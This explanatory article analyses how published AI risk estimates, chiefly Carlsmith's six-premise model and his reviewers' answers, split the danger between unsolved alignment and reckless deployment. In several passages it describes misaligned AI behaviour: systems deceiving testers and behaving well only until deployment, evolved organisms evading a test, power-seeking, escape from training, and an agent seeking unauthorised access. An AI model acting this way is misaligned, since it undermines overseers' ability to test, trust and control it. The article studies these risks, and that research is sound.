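# How published AI risk estimates divide the danger between unsolved alignment and reckless deployment

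## What it means to split the risk between alignment and deployment

Researchers and forecasters have published many estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe for humanity, but the estimates cover different outcomes. Some cover only human extinction. Others cover existential catastrophe, which is the permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. Still others cover AI takeover, in which AI systems that do not share human values end up governing the world, whether or not people survive.

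Most of these estimates concern misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals, or seeks power, in ways its developers did not intend. For misalignment to end in catastrophe, two things generally have to go wrong. The technical failure step is that no adequate method exists for making a powerful AI system pursue what its developers intend. The deployment step is that somebody puts a misaligned system to use, inside or outside the developer's organisation. How an author divides the danger between these steps affects what they are likely to recommend, since research addresses the technical problem and regulation mostly addresses people's conduct.

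### The chain of probabilities

A technology that nobody can make safe does no harm unless people use it. The philosopher Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of aircraft. If engineers could not build planes that reliably stay in the air, people would stop flying rather than keep dying in crashes. Firms also have a financial incentive to avoid failures. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Carlsmith worries that these incentives work best against systems that fail visibly. People may want to use a misaligned system because it is very useful and behaves well throughout testing.

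Forecasters combine the two steps using conditional probability, the chance of one event given that others have happened. Suppose an author thinks there is a 60 percent chance that alignment is unsolved when powerful systems arrive, and a 50 percent chance that, if it is unsolved, somebody deploys a misaligned system with catastrophic results. The risk is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 percent. The second estimate has to assume that alignment is unsolved, because this can affect whether developers deploy. If they know they lack a safe method, they may hold back, which would make deployment less likely than it is overall.

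Real estimates often include more steps, such as whether the system seeks power on a large scale and whether people manage to stop it. Carlsmith's estimate, for example, multiplies the probabilities of six premises. He warns that people find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are. Multiplying many premises also tends to produce a low total, because forecasters hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability. The product is also a lower bound, because catastrophe can happen even if one of the premises is false.

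*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) offers no numbers, but says that each link in a path to disaster needs its own argument. Evidence for one link, such as a laboratory demonstration that a system learned the wrong goal, does not support the whole path. Blocking a link lowers the risk along that path, but other paths may remain open.

### Three ways a misaligned system comes into use

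Carlsmith divides the decision to deploy into what the decision-makers believe about the system and what advantages and disadvantages they weigh. This division yields three quite different kinds of deployment, and a single probability can cover all three.

In undetected deployment, the system passes its tests and nobody has good evidence of a problem. The system may be deceiving its testers, because it can predict what they want to see and stands to gain influence once in use. It may also behave well in testing without any deception, and misbehave only when it later meets circumstances that trigger the misbehaviour. Carlsmith reports an early and very simple case from simulated evolution. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast his digital organisms replicated, so he had the program measure each mutant in an isolated test environment and delete it if it replicated faster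 than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating during the test. When Ofria randomised the test's inputs, they evolved to hold back only part of the time, which let some of them pass.

In misjudged deployment, by contrast, there is evidence of a problem, but the decision-makers misread it. They may overrate their ability to predict or control the system. They may also have seen an earlier, weaker system misbehave, trained the behaviour away, and assumed they had fixed the problem when the underlying goal was still there.

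Knowing deployment means deploying a system despite being aware of a serious chance that it is misaligned. Carlsmith expects that some actors may do this even if it could kill them, at least if they think the risk is small and the prize is large. He notes that people have often risked their lives for power, glory, an ideology or a scientific discovery.

Deployment is reckless in the full sense only if the deployer is aware of the danger. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) helps to show why by separating an agent's causal responsibility for an outcome from the blame the agent deserves. A doctor whose drug kills a patient may be fully responsible in the causal sense, yet deserve no blame if he had no idea that the drug harms people with high blood pressure. Halpern defines the degree of blame, roughly, as the responsibility the agent should have expected to bear, given what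 he knew before acting. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a man dead, but only one rifle held live bullets and nobody knew which. The marksman with that rifle is wholly responsible for the death, and each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. In *Responsibility and blame*, where this definition first appeared, an agent can have a responsibility of 1 and a blame of 0 if he was certain, wrongly, that his own rifle held blanks.

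The same measure applies to an AI developer. In an example with invented numbers, three developers each release a system that turns out to be misaligned and causes a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. All three have a responsibility of 1. The first had sound tests and put the chance of misalignment at 1 percent, so its degree of blame is 0.01. The second believed the chance was 30 percent and released the system anyway, so its degree of blame is 0.3. The third believed the chance was 1 percent when its own evidence supported 30 percent. Its degree of blame is 0.01 if judged by what it believed and 0.3 if judged by what it should have believed. Halpern remarks that legal arguments may depend on what a person should have known. On this measure, a developer that negligently misjudges the risk can therefore be as blameworthy as one that knowingly accepts it.

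An author can give deployment a high probability and still have a fairly good opinion of developers. Suppose an author puts the chance of deployment, given an unsolved problem, at 50 percent, with 30 points for undetected problems, 15 for misjudgement and 5 for knowing risk-taking. Most of that number would fall if researchers found better ways to detect misalignment, which is technical work. The border between the two steps is also unclear when nobody decides to deploy the system. Carlsmith calls it "unintentional deployment" when a system breaks out of its training environment and gains influence in the world before its developers have chosen to release it.

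### Misuse

The dangers described so far come from a system that does something its developers did not want. Misuse is the risk that people will cause harm or seize power with an AI system that does what they ask.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish misuse, where the user has bad intent, from misalignment, where the AI system does. They separate the two because the defences differ. A developer guards against misuse by restricting access, watching for dangerous requests and protecting the model from theft. To guard against misalignment, it tries to train a system with the right goals and, in case that fails, treats the system as an untrusted insider. The paper lists two further areas, honest mistakes by the AI and structural risks in which no single party is at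 fault. The areas can overlap, since a misaligned system might, for example, recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the laboratory.

Their definition of misuse requires that the user act against the developer's wishes, so it excludes a case in which a developer's own leaders use an obedient system to take over a country. The broader definition includes this case, which matters here because nothing technical has failed and no misaligned system has been deployed.

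Misuse also changes the total. In the earlier example, the author gives a 60 percent chance that alignment goes unsolved and, if it does, a 50 percent chance of catastrophic deployment, which makes a 30 percent risk. If the author also gives a 10 percent chance that someone catastrophically misuses an obedient system when alignment is solved, that adds 10 percent of the remaining 40, or 4 points. The total is then 34 percent, leaving aside misuse in the worlds where alignment fails. If researchers solved alignment for certain, the 30 points would vanish, but the misuse risk would rise from 4 percent to 10 because there would be more worlds with obedient systems to misuse.

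In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) defend a stronger version of this concern. They hold that misaligned AGI poses catastrophic risks and that aligned AGI creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of misuse. They think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle. Carlsmith leaves misuse out of his total, so his figure and an estimate for all AI catastrophes measure different things.

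### Why a product does not apportion blame

It is tempting to look at the factors in an estimate and take the largest as the main cause. This is a mistake. In the simple model,

risk = P(unsolved) × P(deployed given unsolved),

the two factors have the same standing. With 60 and 50 percent the risk is 30 percent. Halve either factor and the risk falls to 15 percent, and if either falls to zero no risk is left.

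Suppose one author puts the chance that alignment stays unsolved at 90 percent, and the chance that people then deploy anyway at 20 percent. Another author reverses the two numbers. Both arrive at a risk of 18 percent. The first author thinks a technical solution is very unlikely but expects people to hold back without one. The second expects researchers to solve the problem but has little hope for restraint if they don't. Each author gives the lower number to the step where they expect disaster to be averted, and the higher number to the step where they expect little help. A higher number therefore doesn't assign that step a larger share of the blame.

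The factors also don't show where effort would do the most good. If the first author's chance of an unsolved problem fell from 90 to 80 percent, the risk would fall from 18 to 16 percent. If the chance of deployment fell from 20 to 10 percent instead, the risk would fall to 9 percent. A cut of a fixed size lowers the risk more when it is made to the smaller factor, but it may also be much harder to achieve, and the product doesn't measure that difficulty.

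Epidemiologists faced this problem long ago, because many diseases need several causes at once. *The causal pie model* (Wensink, Westendorp and Baudisch, 2014) explains it with a household lamp, an example from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman. To shine, the lamp needs all of a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a power grid and a power source. Each is therefore 100 percent causative, so the causes add up to 500 percent and none is more causative than the others. Similarly, when wood is so wet that a fire needs both lightning and a dropped match, Halpern's measure gives each a responsibility of 1.

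People can instead ask which cause explains the differences between cases, but the answer depends on the surroundings. Wensink and colleagues use the example of phenylketonuria, a disease that requires both a mutated gene and a diet containing a certain amino acid. On Earth nearly everyone eats the amino acid, so genes explain who falls ill. On an imaginary planet where everyone has the mutation and diets vary, diet explains it, though the biology is the same. Doctors on Earth treat the disease through diet, even though genes explain the variation there.

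### A table that does allow a split

To divide the risk, an author has to state how large it would be under each combination of conditions, including those the author does not expect. The following numbers are invented.

| Risk of catastrophe | Careful developers | Careless developers |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | 1% | 10% |
| Alignment is hard | 20% | 70% |

The risk rises by 69 percentage points from the best cell to the worst, and how much of that is due to difficulty depends on which condition changes first. If alignment becomes hard while developers are still careful, the risk rises from 1 to 20 percent, so difficulty adds 19 points and carelessness then adds 50. If developers become careless first, the risk rises from 1 to 10 percent, so carelessness adds only 9 points and difficulty then adds 60.

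The Shapley method, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains of cooperation among players in a game, averages each factor's contribution over all the orders in which the factors can be added. Difficulty receives (19 + 60) / 2 = 39.5 points and carelessness receives (50 + 9) / 2 = 29.5 points, for a total of 69. Equivalently, difficulty alone adds 19 points and carelessness alone adds 9, and the other 41 points, which appear only when both are present, are split equally.

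If the risk is simply the product of the two factors, so that there is no risk unless both steps fail, the method assigns half of it to each step whatever the factors are. Factors of 90 and 20 percent give 9 points to each step, and so do factors of 20 and 90 percent. The four cells permit an uneven split because they also include how dangerous each condition is without the other.

Epidemiology has used the same averaging. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* (Mason and Tu, 2008) describes how Geir Egil Eide and Olaf Gefeller applied it to chronic cough. Smoking accounted for 41.2 percent of cases, and smoking and workplace dust together for 51.2 percent, so dust received 10.0 percent when smoking was counted first. The number of possible orders grows quickly with more factors. *Approaches to quantify the contribution of multiple anemia risk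 factors* gives it as *m*! for *m* factors, so six factors require 720 orders.

There are two serious objections to the average. Mason and Tu prefer a single order that follows the causal sequence, with earlier influences first. The difficulty of alignment arguably exists before anyone decides about deployment, so this order would give difficulty 19 points and carelessness 50. They also cite Rowe and colleagues' criticism that removing one risk factor completely while the other stays the same is unrealistic. This applies to AI too, because developers might grow careless if they found alignment easy, or be frightened into taking more care if it were visibly hard.

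Even with the order settled, the split depends on the baseline. *Attributable risk from distributed lag models* explains, for exposures and disease, that an attributable fraction compares what happened with a reference state that never occurred. The 39.5 and 29.5 points use an easy problem in careful hands as that state. Someone who takes the difficulty of alignment as given would start from the hard problem with careful developers, where the risk is 20 percent, and attribute all 50 points of the rise to 70 percent to carelessness. If careless developers are taken as given instead, the baseline is 10 percent and all 60 points of the rise are due to difficulty. Greenblatt's takeover estimates cover five levels of political will, meaning how much delay, money and restraint companies and governments accept for the sake of safety. They vary the care but not the difficulty, so they supply only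 part of such a table.

The definition of "careful" matters just as much. In the table, careful developers with a hard problem still run a 20 percent risk, so they presumably deploy something. Suppose they instead release nothing until they can show that it is safe, and that this lowers that risk to 2 percent while the other three cells stay the same. Difficulty then adds 1 point if it changes first and 60 if it changes second, an average of 30.5. Carelessness adds 9 points if it changes first and 68 if it changes second, an average of 38.5. Carelessness now has the larger share, although alignment is no easier than before and careless developers are no worse.

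## Carlsmith's six-premise estimate

Carlsmith estimates the chance that, by 2070, misaligned AI systems take power from humanity and so cause an existential catastrophe. His argument covers only what he calls APS systems, which have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion, but it need not outperform them at everything. It makes plans using a model of the world that represents fairly accurately what it would gain from having power over people.

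A system is practically PS-aligned (power-seeking-aligned) if it does not seek power in unintended ways on any input it actually receives. Carlsmith gives each premise a credence, or degree of belief, assuming all the earlier premises are true. The last two columns of the table are calculated from his credences.

| Premise (by 2070) | Credence | Product so far | Total if this premise were certain |
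|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| 3. It is much harder to build practically PS-aligned systems than misaligned ones that are still "superficially attractive to deploy" | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
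| 5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

Carlsmith rounds the total to about 5 percent and says he would probably add a point or two for scenarios that don't fit the premises. When he entered low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 0.1 to about 40 percent. His central estimate also moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had in mind. The total is this sensitive because it is the product of six probabilities. Raising all six from 32 to 86 percent, for example, raises the total from about 0.1 to about 40 percent.

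If the difficulty of building a safe system (premise 3) were certain, the total would rise to 12.8 percent. If the trillion-dollar damage (premise 4) were certain, it would rise only to 7.9 percent. The first increase is larger because Carlsmith's credence in premise 3 is lower. This does not make technical difficulty the larger cause, for the reasons given in the previous section.

### The higher figure of 2022 and later statements

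In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 percent. He did not give new credences for the premises, and the paper still lists the old ones.

Several changes could account for the rise. If he had become certain that APS systems would be feasible and that people would have strong incentives to build them, and changed nothing else, the product would be 9.9 percent. The point or two that he adds for other scenarios would take the total just past 10. Faster AI progress and stronger demand could therefore explain the new figure, provided that it is not far above 10 percent. He may instead have become more pessimistic about one or more of the later premises, and the diagnosis depends heavily on which ones. Raising premise 3 alone from 40 to 78 percent would bring the product to 10 percent, as would raising premises 3, 4 and 5 to 50, 81 and 50 percent.

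Carlsmith is blunter in the more recent *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), written as he moved from a philanthropic funder to an AI developer. He gives a "double-digit" probability that the technology that companies like Anthropic are building will destroy humanity's entire future. That statement has no 2070 deadline and does not mention power-seeking, so it isn't simply an update of the 2021 figure. He adds that no developer has an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) at a level of risk that a prudent civilisation would accept. He thinks the solution in principle is to make sure that nobody builds it until people understand much better how to do so safely.

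A later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, treats restraint as one of three "security factors", alongside safety progress and risk evaluation. These writings separate the technical problem from people's conduct more cleanly than the six premises do.

### Why none of the premises is purely technical

Both sides of the comparison in Premise 3 depend partly on people, although the premise looks like the technical failure step. On the safe system's side, Carlsmith thinks full PS-alignment, meaning no misaligned power-seeking on any physically possible input, will be very difficult. Current methods search for systems that score well on some measure, without controlling what the systems aim at. For example, if every training maze has a green arrow beside its exit, a system may learn to look for green arrows, and it will then go to the arrow even when someone moves the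 arrow away from the exit.

Practical PS-alignment is a lower standard, and Carlsmith finds its difficulty much harder to judge. Developers can reach it by controlling a system's objectives or by limiting its abilities or circumstances. A system skilled at one kind of medical research that can't hack or persuade is much less dangerous than a general one, and may be about as useful for curing cancer. Limiting a system's circumstances is like denying a contractor, who may want money for himself, access to the company's bank account. Carlsmith has kept this distinction in his later work. The notes to his podcast, *Joe Carlsmith Audio*, summarise a 2025 essay as holding that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter.

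Such limits are partly technical, but someone has to choose them and keep them in place even when a more general or less restricted system would make more money.

The other side of the comparison is a misaligned system that is attractive to deploy, and whether a system is attractive depends on the judgement of whoever might deploy it. Carlsmith's reasons for this attraction cover all three kinds of deployment described earlier (undetected, misjudged and knowing). He attributes knowing deployment to competition and to differences in caution. If every buyer demanded strong evidence of safety, few misaligned systems would be attractive, and the premise could be false even though nobody had found a better alignment method.

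An appendix to the report lets readers estimate how much of premise 3 depends on demand. In it, Carlsmith condenses the argument into three premises: that APS systems become feasible (65 percent), that safe ones are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones (35 percent), and that deployed misaligned systems disempower people on a catastrophic scale (20 percent). The product is 4.6 percent, which he again rounds to about 5 percent.

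The middle figure is 35 rather than 40 percent because it no longer assumes strong incentives to build the systems. Carlsmith gives those incentives a credence of 80 percent, so the two versions imply

35% = 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × *x*,

where *x* is his credence in the difficulty premise when incentives are weak. This makes *x* 15 percent. The result is rough, since an error of two points in the 35 would move it to 5 or 25. Even so, his credence seems to fall by more than half when people have little reason to want the systems. His explanation is that without such incentives a system is less likely to count as superficially attractive. The technical task of aligning it would be much the same.

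Premise 4 depends partly on how people respond to warning shots, which are visible but limited failures by weaker systems that reveal the danger before a catastrophe. Carlsmith expects a good number of these before damage reaches a trillion dollars, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so the premise can be true only if people have not responded to them adequately. The possibility that they will respond adequately is one reason he leaves a 35 percent chance that the premise is false. He also thinks the systems may be too limited to do so much harm, and that companies and governments have strong reasons to prevent it.

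Warnings can fail for technical reasons. A developer who penalises a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people would detect. More capable systems may also be better at avoiding detection, so warnings may become rarer as the danger grows. Warnings can also fail because people don't act on them. Carlsmith points to climate change, where scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to form a consensus by the 1980s, yet the problem is still getting worse.

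Premise 5 depends on how well people correct failures once systems are in use. Carlsmith thinks serious incidents could lead to product recalls, new laws, international agreements or even bans. Countries have held back from technologies before, using less nuclear power partly because of accidents and not taking up human cloning. But correction may come too late if AI abilities grow very fast. It may also fail if safe methods carry a high "alignment tax", meaning extra cost or lost performance, because careful developers would then fall behind careless ones. This risk depends both on the size of the tax, which is a technical matter, and on whether developers choose to accept it.

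A change in either human caution or technical progress would change Carlsmith's credences in premises 3, 4 and 5. If developers turn out to be more careless than he assumed, and this adds 15 percentage points to each credence, the overall estimate rises from 5.1 to 12.0 percent. If a better alignment method instead lowers each by 15 points, the estimate falls to 1.5 percent. But greater caution could also lower them by 15 points, and disappointing research could raise them by as much. The credences would be the same in either case, so readers can't tell from them whether caution or technical progress had changed.

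### How Carlsmith models the decision to deploy

Carlsmith treats deployment as the point at which a system leaves the laboratory and takes up a position of influence in the world, though in practice this may happen gradually. He examines why decision-makers might deploy a misaligned system instead of testing it further, retraining it or scrapping it. How likely they think misalignment is depends on how much effort they put into testing, how good their tools are, how closely the tests resemble real use, and whether the system is deceiving them.

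The benefits that decision-makers weigh include profit, power, prestige, the excitement of discovery, cures for diseases, and staying ahead of a rival. A misaligned system can still provide some of these, because it may earn money for years before it does any harm. They weigh these benefits against the drawbacks of a product that doesn't work, legal and reputational damage, danger to themselves and their families, and concern for everyone else.

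Carlsmith presents this as a diagram and calls it a toy model. It can be written as a formula. Let *q* be the probability the decision-makers give to misalignment, *B* the benefit if the system is aligned, *b* the benefit they collect even if it isn't, *C* the cost to them of misalignment, and *A* the value of their best alternative. They deploy if

(1 − *q*) × *B* + *q* × (*b* − *C*) > *A*.

With invented values of *B* = 100, *b* = 40, *C* = 500 and *A* = 20, a developer deploys whenever it thinks the chance of misalignment is below about 14 percent. A developer that puts the chance at 10 percent therefore deploys knowing the risk, and reasons correctly about its own interests in doing so.

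Most of the risk factors that Carlsmith singles out correspond to changes in these terms. One is that the decision-makers bear only part of the harm. If the harm from misalignment is 50,000 for the world but still 500 for the developer, and the other values stay the same, deployment is worthwhile for the world only when the chance of misalignment is below about 0.16 percent, while the developer's limit remains 14 percent. Carlsmith compares this to carbon emissions, but notes that AI developers have more reason for caution, because emitters suffer little from their own emissions, whereas a large AI failure could kill the people who caused it.

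Competition makes waiting less attractive. If a rival would take the market, making waiting worth −30 instead of 20, the highest risk the developer will accept rises from 14 to 23 percent. The rival may then accept more risk to keep up, which puts more pressure on the first developer. This pattern is called racing: developers or states cut safety work because they fear a rival will get there first. Carlsmith doubts that it is inevitable. Drug companies also gain from being first to market, but liability, regulation and market forces seem to have prevented a collapse of safety standards. He considers how far AI will be similar an empirical question.

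The number of developers matters because a single incautious one may be enough to cause a catastrophe. If each developer independently has a 5 percent chance of deploying a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does so is 23 percent with five developers and 64 percent with twenty. But real developers are not independent. If a safe method is easy for one of them, it is probably easy for the others, and then the number of developers matters much less.

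A system that behaves well only until people deploy it may deceive a developer into putting *q* at 5 percent instead of 30. Carlsmith expects cruder systems to lie in cruder ways, which would alert people to the problem. But he compares detecting these lies to catching a child in a lie, which is poor preparation for detecting the lies of an adult much cleverer than oneself.

### Blatant failure and known danger

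Carlsmith does not expect anyone to deliberately deploy a system that is already "blatantly failing" to behave as intended, because it would not be useful. Household robots that killed people's cats would be hard to sell, and even irresponsible companies test their products. But he finds it plausible that at some point nearly all reasonably cautious actors will know that existing AI agents are prone to seek power in some realistic circumstances, and that people will use the agents anyway.

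The two claims are compatible, because the system in the first case isn't useful enough to deploy. In terms of the formula, a robot that kills cats offers almost no benefit to weigh against its harm, while an agent that designs vaccines and seeks power only in rare conditions offers a very large benefit.

Carlsmith illustrates this with imaginary chimpanzees that scientists have engineered to be cleverer than people. In the laboratory, they produce cancer drugs and military strategies in return for food and entertainment, but they would seize power if they could. A pandemic would create strong pressure to let them design a vaccine, and politicians and companies that refused their help would lose to those that accepted it. Everyone could know that the chimpanzees would seize power given the chance, and still end up giving them more and more influence.

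Carlsmith's estimate therefore includes cases where people deploy a system they know is misaligned. He expects less responsible actors to do this first, which would then put pressure on the rest. He is less clear about systems that usually behave well, such as an agent that completes 99 tasks well and on the hundredth tries to obtain access that nobody gave it. Its developer has seen it fail but might not withdraw it, because it is extremely useful.

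Carlsmith justifies his 40 percent for premise 3 partly by expecting restraint in cases like this. He expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems, and he expects fear of regulation, liability and personal harm to make doubtful systems less attractive. His remarks about cautious actors who know the danger suggest that this restraint will not hold everywhere. A reader who gives those remarks more weight than the effect of testing has a reason, unrelated to the difficulty of alignment, to put premise 3 above 40 percent.

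### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics think the method produces totals that are too low. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the error the "multiple-stage fallacy": breaking an event into many stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying them into a small number. The most serious part of the problem, which Carlsmith himself warns of, is that forecasters treat the premises as less correlated than they are.

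Suppose, for example, that the world is equally likely to be competent or incompetent at handling AI. Disaster requires six steps, each with a 40 percent chance of happening in a competent world and an 80 percent chance in an incompetent one. Averaged over the two worlds, each step has a 60 percent chance. A forecaster who multiplies these six 60 percent chances together gets 4.7 percent.

The correct total is the average of 0.4⁶ and 0.8⁶, which is 13.3 percent. If the first few steps have happened, the world is probably the incompetent one, so the later steps are more likely than they first seemed. A forecaster who took this into account would give the first step a probability of 60 percent and the sixth 79 percent.

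Carlsmith does revise his credences in this way to some extent. He writes that trillion-dollar failures become much more likely if we assume that people want APS systems and that safe ones are much harder to build, and he gives them 65 percent, which is high for an unprecedented event. His 40 percent for full disempowerment is more open to criticism. By that stage the world has failed to heed warnings and has suffered enormous damage from systems it can't fully control, and Carlsmith himself says that things would look dire. Raising that premise from 40 to 60 percent would make the total 7.7 percent. Adding ten points to each of premises 3, 4 and 5 instead would make it 9.3 percent.

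Carlsmith checks in two ways whether the number of premises is pulling the total down. If it were, a version with three premises should give a higher result, but it gives 4.6 percent, compared with 5.1 percent for the original six. He also restates the argument as a list of ways catastrophe might fail to happen, and reaches a 95 percent chance of avoiding it. He concedes that neither check is independent, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises and tried to keep his probabilities consistent across versions.

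His better reply is that an estimate without stages has its own bias. If a catastrophe requires several separate things to happen, a forecaster who judges it in one step may overlook some of them. Multiplying probabilities has also produced extreme pessimism. Suppose someone lists six things that must all go right for humanity to survive and gives each a 61 percent chance. Survival then has a probability of about 5 percent. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for instance, thinks that many things must go right if humanity is to avoid catastrophe. Whether to multiply steps towards disaster or steps towards safety depends on what one expects to happen by default.

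The criticism therefore gives some reason to think that 5 percent was too low, as Carlsmith soon came to believe. It doesn't indicate whether the missing risk comes from the technical problem or from people's conduct, since a forecaster can fail to revise the estimate for either.

### Two situations within one premise

A separate objection came from people who built an interactive model of Carlsmith's argument, in which users can enter their own credences. They pointed out that premise 3 can be true in two very different situations. In one, careful leading developers have aligned systems, while reckless rivals build misaligned ones because these are cheaper or quicker to make. In the other, nobody can align an APS system. Aligned systems could help defend against misaligned ones only in the first situation, but the credences for the later premises have to average over both.

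The same averages can fit opposite explanations of the danger. The table gives two invented cases. In each, the overall chance of trillion-dollar damage is 65 percent and the chance that such damage leads to disempowerment is about 40 percent, as in Carlsmith's estimate.

| Case | Situation | Share of worlds where premise 3 is true | Chance of premise 4 | Chance of premise 5, given premise 4 | Share of the risk |
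|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Careful leaders, reckless rivals | 50% | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| A | Nobody can align | 50% | 80% | 52.5% | 81% |
| B | Careful leaders, reckless rivals | 80% | 60% | 33% | 61% |
| B | Nobody can align | 20% | 85% | 60% | 39% |

In case A, four fifths of the risk comes from worlds where no method of alignment exists, and better research looks like the main hope. In case B, three fifths comes from worlds where a method exists but some developers don't use it, so regulation or agreement among rivals is more urgent. Someone who believed A and someone who believed B could give all six premises the same probabilities and both arrive at 5 percent.

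In Carlsmith's defence, the product is still correct as long as the averages are. He compares safe systems with attractive unsafe ones, instead of treating alignment as simply possible or impossible, because an aligned system that costs far more than a misaligned one may never come into wide use. The outcome therefore depends on the difference between them. He also expects future efforts to detect and contain dangerous AI to use other AI systems that people have managed to align, at least in some settings.

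The objection is a bigger problem for anyone trying to tell from the total where the risk comes from. The later credences are also hard to form, because a forecaster has to consider both situations and weight them correctly. Some people who discussed the computer model suggested splitting premise 3 into the chance that somebody builds a misaligned APS system and the difficulty of building an aligned one. To divide the risk between the two situations, a forecaster would also need separate credences for premises 4 and 5 in each, but Carlsmith gives only the combined figures.

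## How reviewers and forecasters filled in the same six premises

Open Philanthropy, the funder where Carlsmith worked, asked outside readers to review his report and give their own probabilities for its premises. Carlsmith collected the answers in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The reviewers included philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters. They all filled in the same form, so readers can trace their disagreements to particular premises. Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, disagreed with Carlsmith mostly about premise 3, the difficulty of alignment (*Alignment report reviewer questions*). Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's numbers for premises 3 and 4 but thought recovering from failures would be much easier (*Alignment report reviewer questions*, 2021).

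The table gives each reviewer's total and their answers for the three premises about alignment and its consequences. The column "3 and 4 together" is the calculated chance, if APS systems are feasible and in demand, that alignment is hard and deployed systems then cause over $1 trillion of damage. Nate Soares merged several of the premises, so his answers don't fit the table.

| Reviewer | 3: alignment is hard | 4: trillion-dollar damage | 3 and 4 together | 5: disempowerment | Total by 2070 |
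|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 75% | 90% | 67.5% | 95% | 65% |
| Lifland | 75% | 90% | 67.5% | 80% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 65% | 80% | 52% | 50% | 12% |
| Nanda | 70% | 63% | 44% | 64% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 40% | 65% | 26% | 40% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 50% | 40% | 20% | 50% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 30% | 95% | 28.5% | 75% | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 80% | 10% | 8% | 90% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 40% | 65% | 26% | 20% | 0.5% |
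| Garfinkel | 15% | 50% | 7.5% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 | no answer | over 80% | – | far below 1% | under 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 0.1% | 30% | 0.03% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |

### Opposite diagnoses with the same result

Garfinkel thinks alignment will probably not be very hard, but if it is, he sees an even chance of enormous damage. The first anonymous reviewer, listed by Carlsmith as a software engineer on an AI research team, thinks alignment will very probably be hard but that enormous damage is very unlikely to follow. The joint probability of hard alignment and enormous damage is 7.5 percent for Garfinkel and 8 percent for the reviewer.

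Garfinkel's low joint figure depends mostly on alignment being manageable, while the engineer's depends mostly on deployed systems not causing great damage even if alignment is hard. If both learned for certain that alignment is hard, Garfinkel's figure would rise from 7.5 to 50 percent, and the engineer's only from 8 to 10. If they instead learned that deployed systems are certain to cause a trillion dollars of damage if alignment is hard, Garfinkel's figure would rise to 15 percent and the engineer's to 80.

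Their totals differ more, at 0.4 and 2 percent, because of the other four premises. The engineer puts 90 percent both on APS systems becoming feasible by 2070 and on damage growing into full disempowerment, while Garfinkel puts 30 percent on each. If Garfinkel had shared the engineer's answers to those four premises, his total would have been 2.1 percent.

The engineer chose 10 percent mainly because they expected warning shots and feedback to let people correct problems before a very large failure. The engineer also found Carlsmith's comparison with climate change misleading, because far more people can emit carbon than could build an APS system. Both reasons concern how people respond to danger and don't depend on an alignment method, although feedback helps only if developers can find out what went wrong and fix it.

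Garfinkel's estimates make the comparison less exact. He explained his 15 percent at length but gave little reason for his 50 percent. He found it hard to judge premises 4 and 5 separately, since a trillion dollars of damage could mean anything from a financial crash to a pandemic. He would have preferred to estimate disempowerment directly. He also assumed that premise 3 covers only fairly serious misalignment. A looser standard would have included many cases too mild to do much damage, raising his estimate for premise 3 and lowering his estimate for premise 4.

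### Doubts that badly trained systems would seek power

Garfinkel's optimism about premise 3 comes from doubts about instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with so many different goals that a system with the wrong goals will probably seek it. He accepts that most possible goals would involve harmful ways of gaining power if a system pursued them perfectly, but he doesn't see why the same should hold for systems that people train.

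To show the gap, he imagines a toy car that can turn its engine on or leave it off. Turning it on makes a vast number of journeys possible, so nearly any goal about where the car goes favours it. Yet if trainers penalise the car whenever it starts the engine, it will quickly learn to leave the engine off. Giving the car thousands of extra speeds makes starting the engine even more useful for most goals, but it doesn't make it any harder to train the car to leave the engine off.

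In another of Garfinkel's examples, trainers penalise a system for all kinds of violence and for using a door marked as a fire exit. Training includes only one such door, so the system learns to avoid that door rather than fire exits in general. In a new building it uses the fire exits but remains non-violent. It is misaligned but does not seek power. Garfinkel thinks training would have to go wrong on a very large scale to turn a helpful assistant into a system that could competently seize power. Along the way, the system would probably make clumsy attempts at violence or manipulation, which its trainers would notice and penalise.

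Carlsmith replied that he worries less about trainers rewarding visibly bad behaviour than about their rewarding a deceptive system for behaving well. Garfinkel conceded that trainers might miss the bad intermediate stages if a system plans by rehearsing its actions in an internal simulation that people can't read. He remained unsure how much this should add to the risk.

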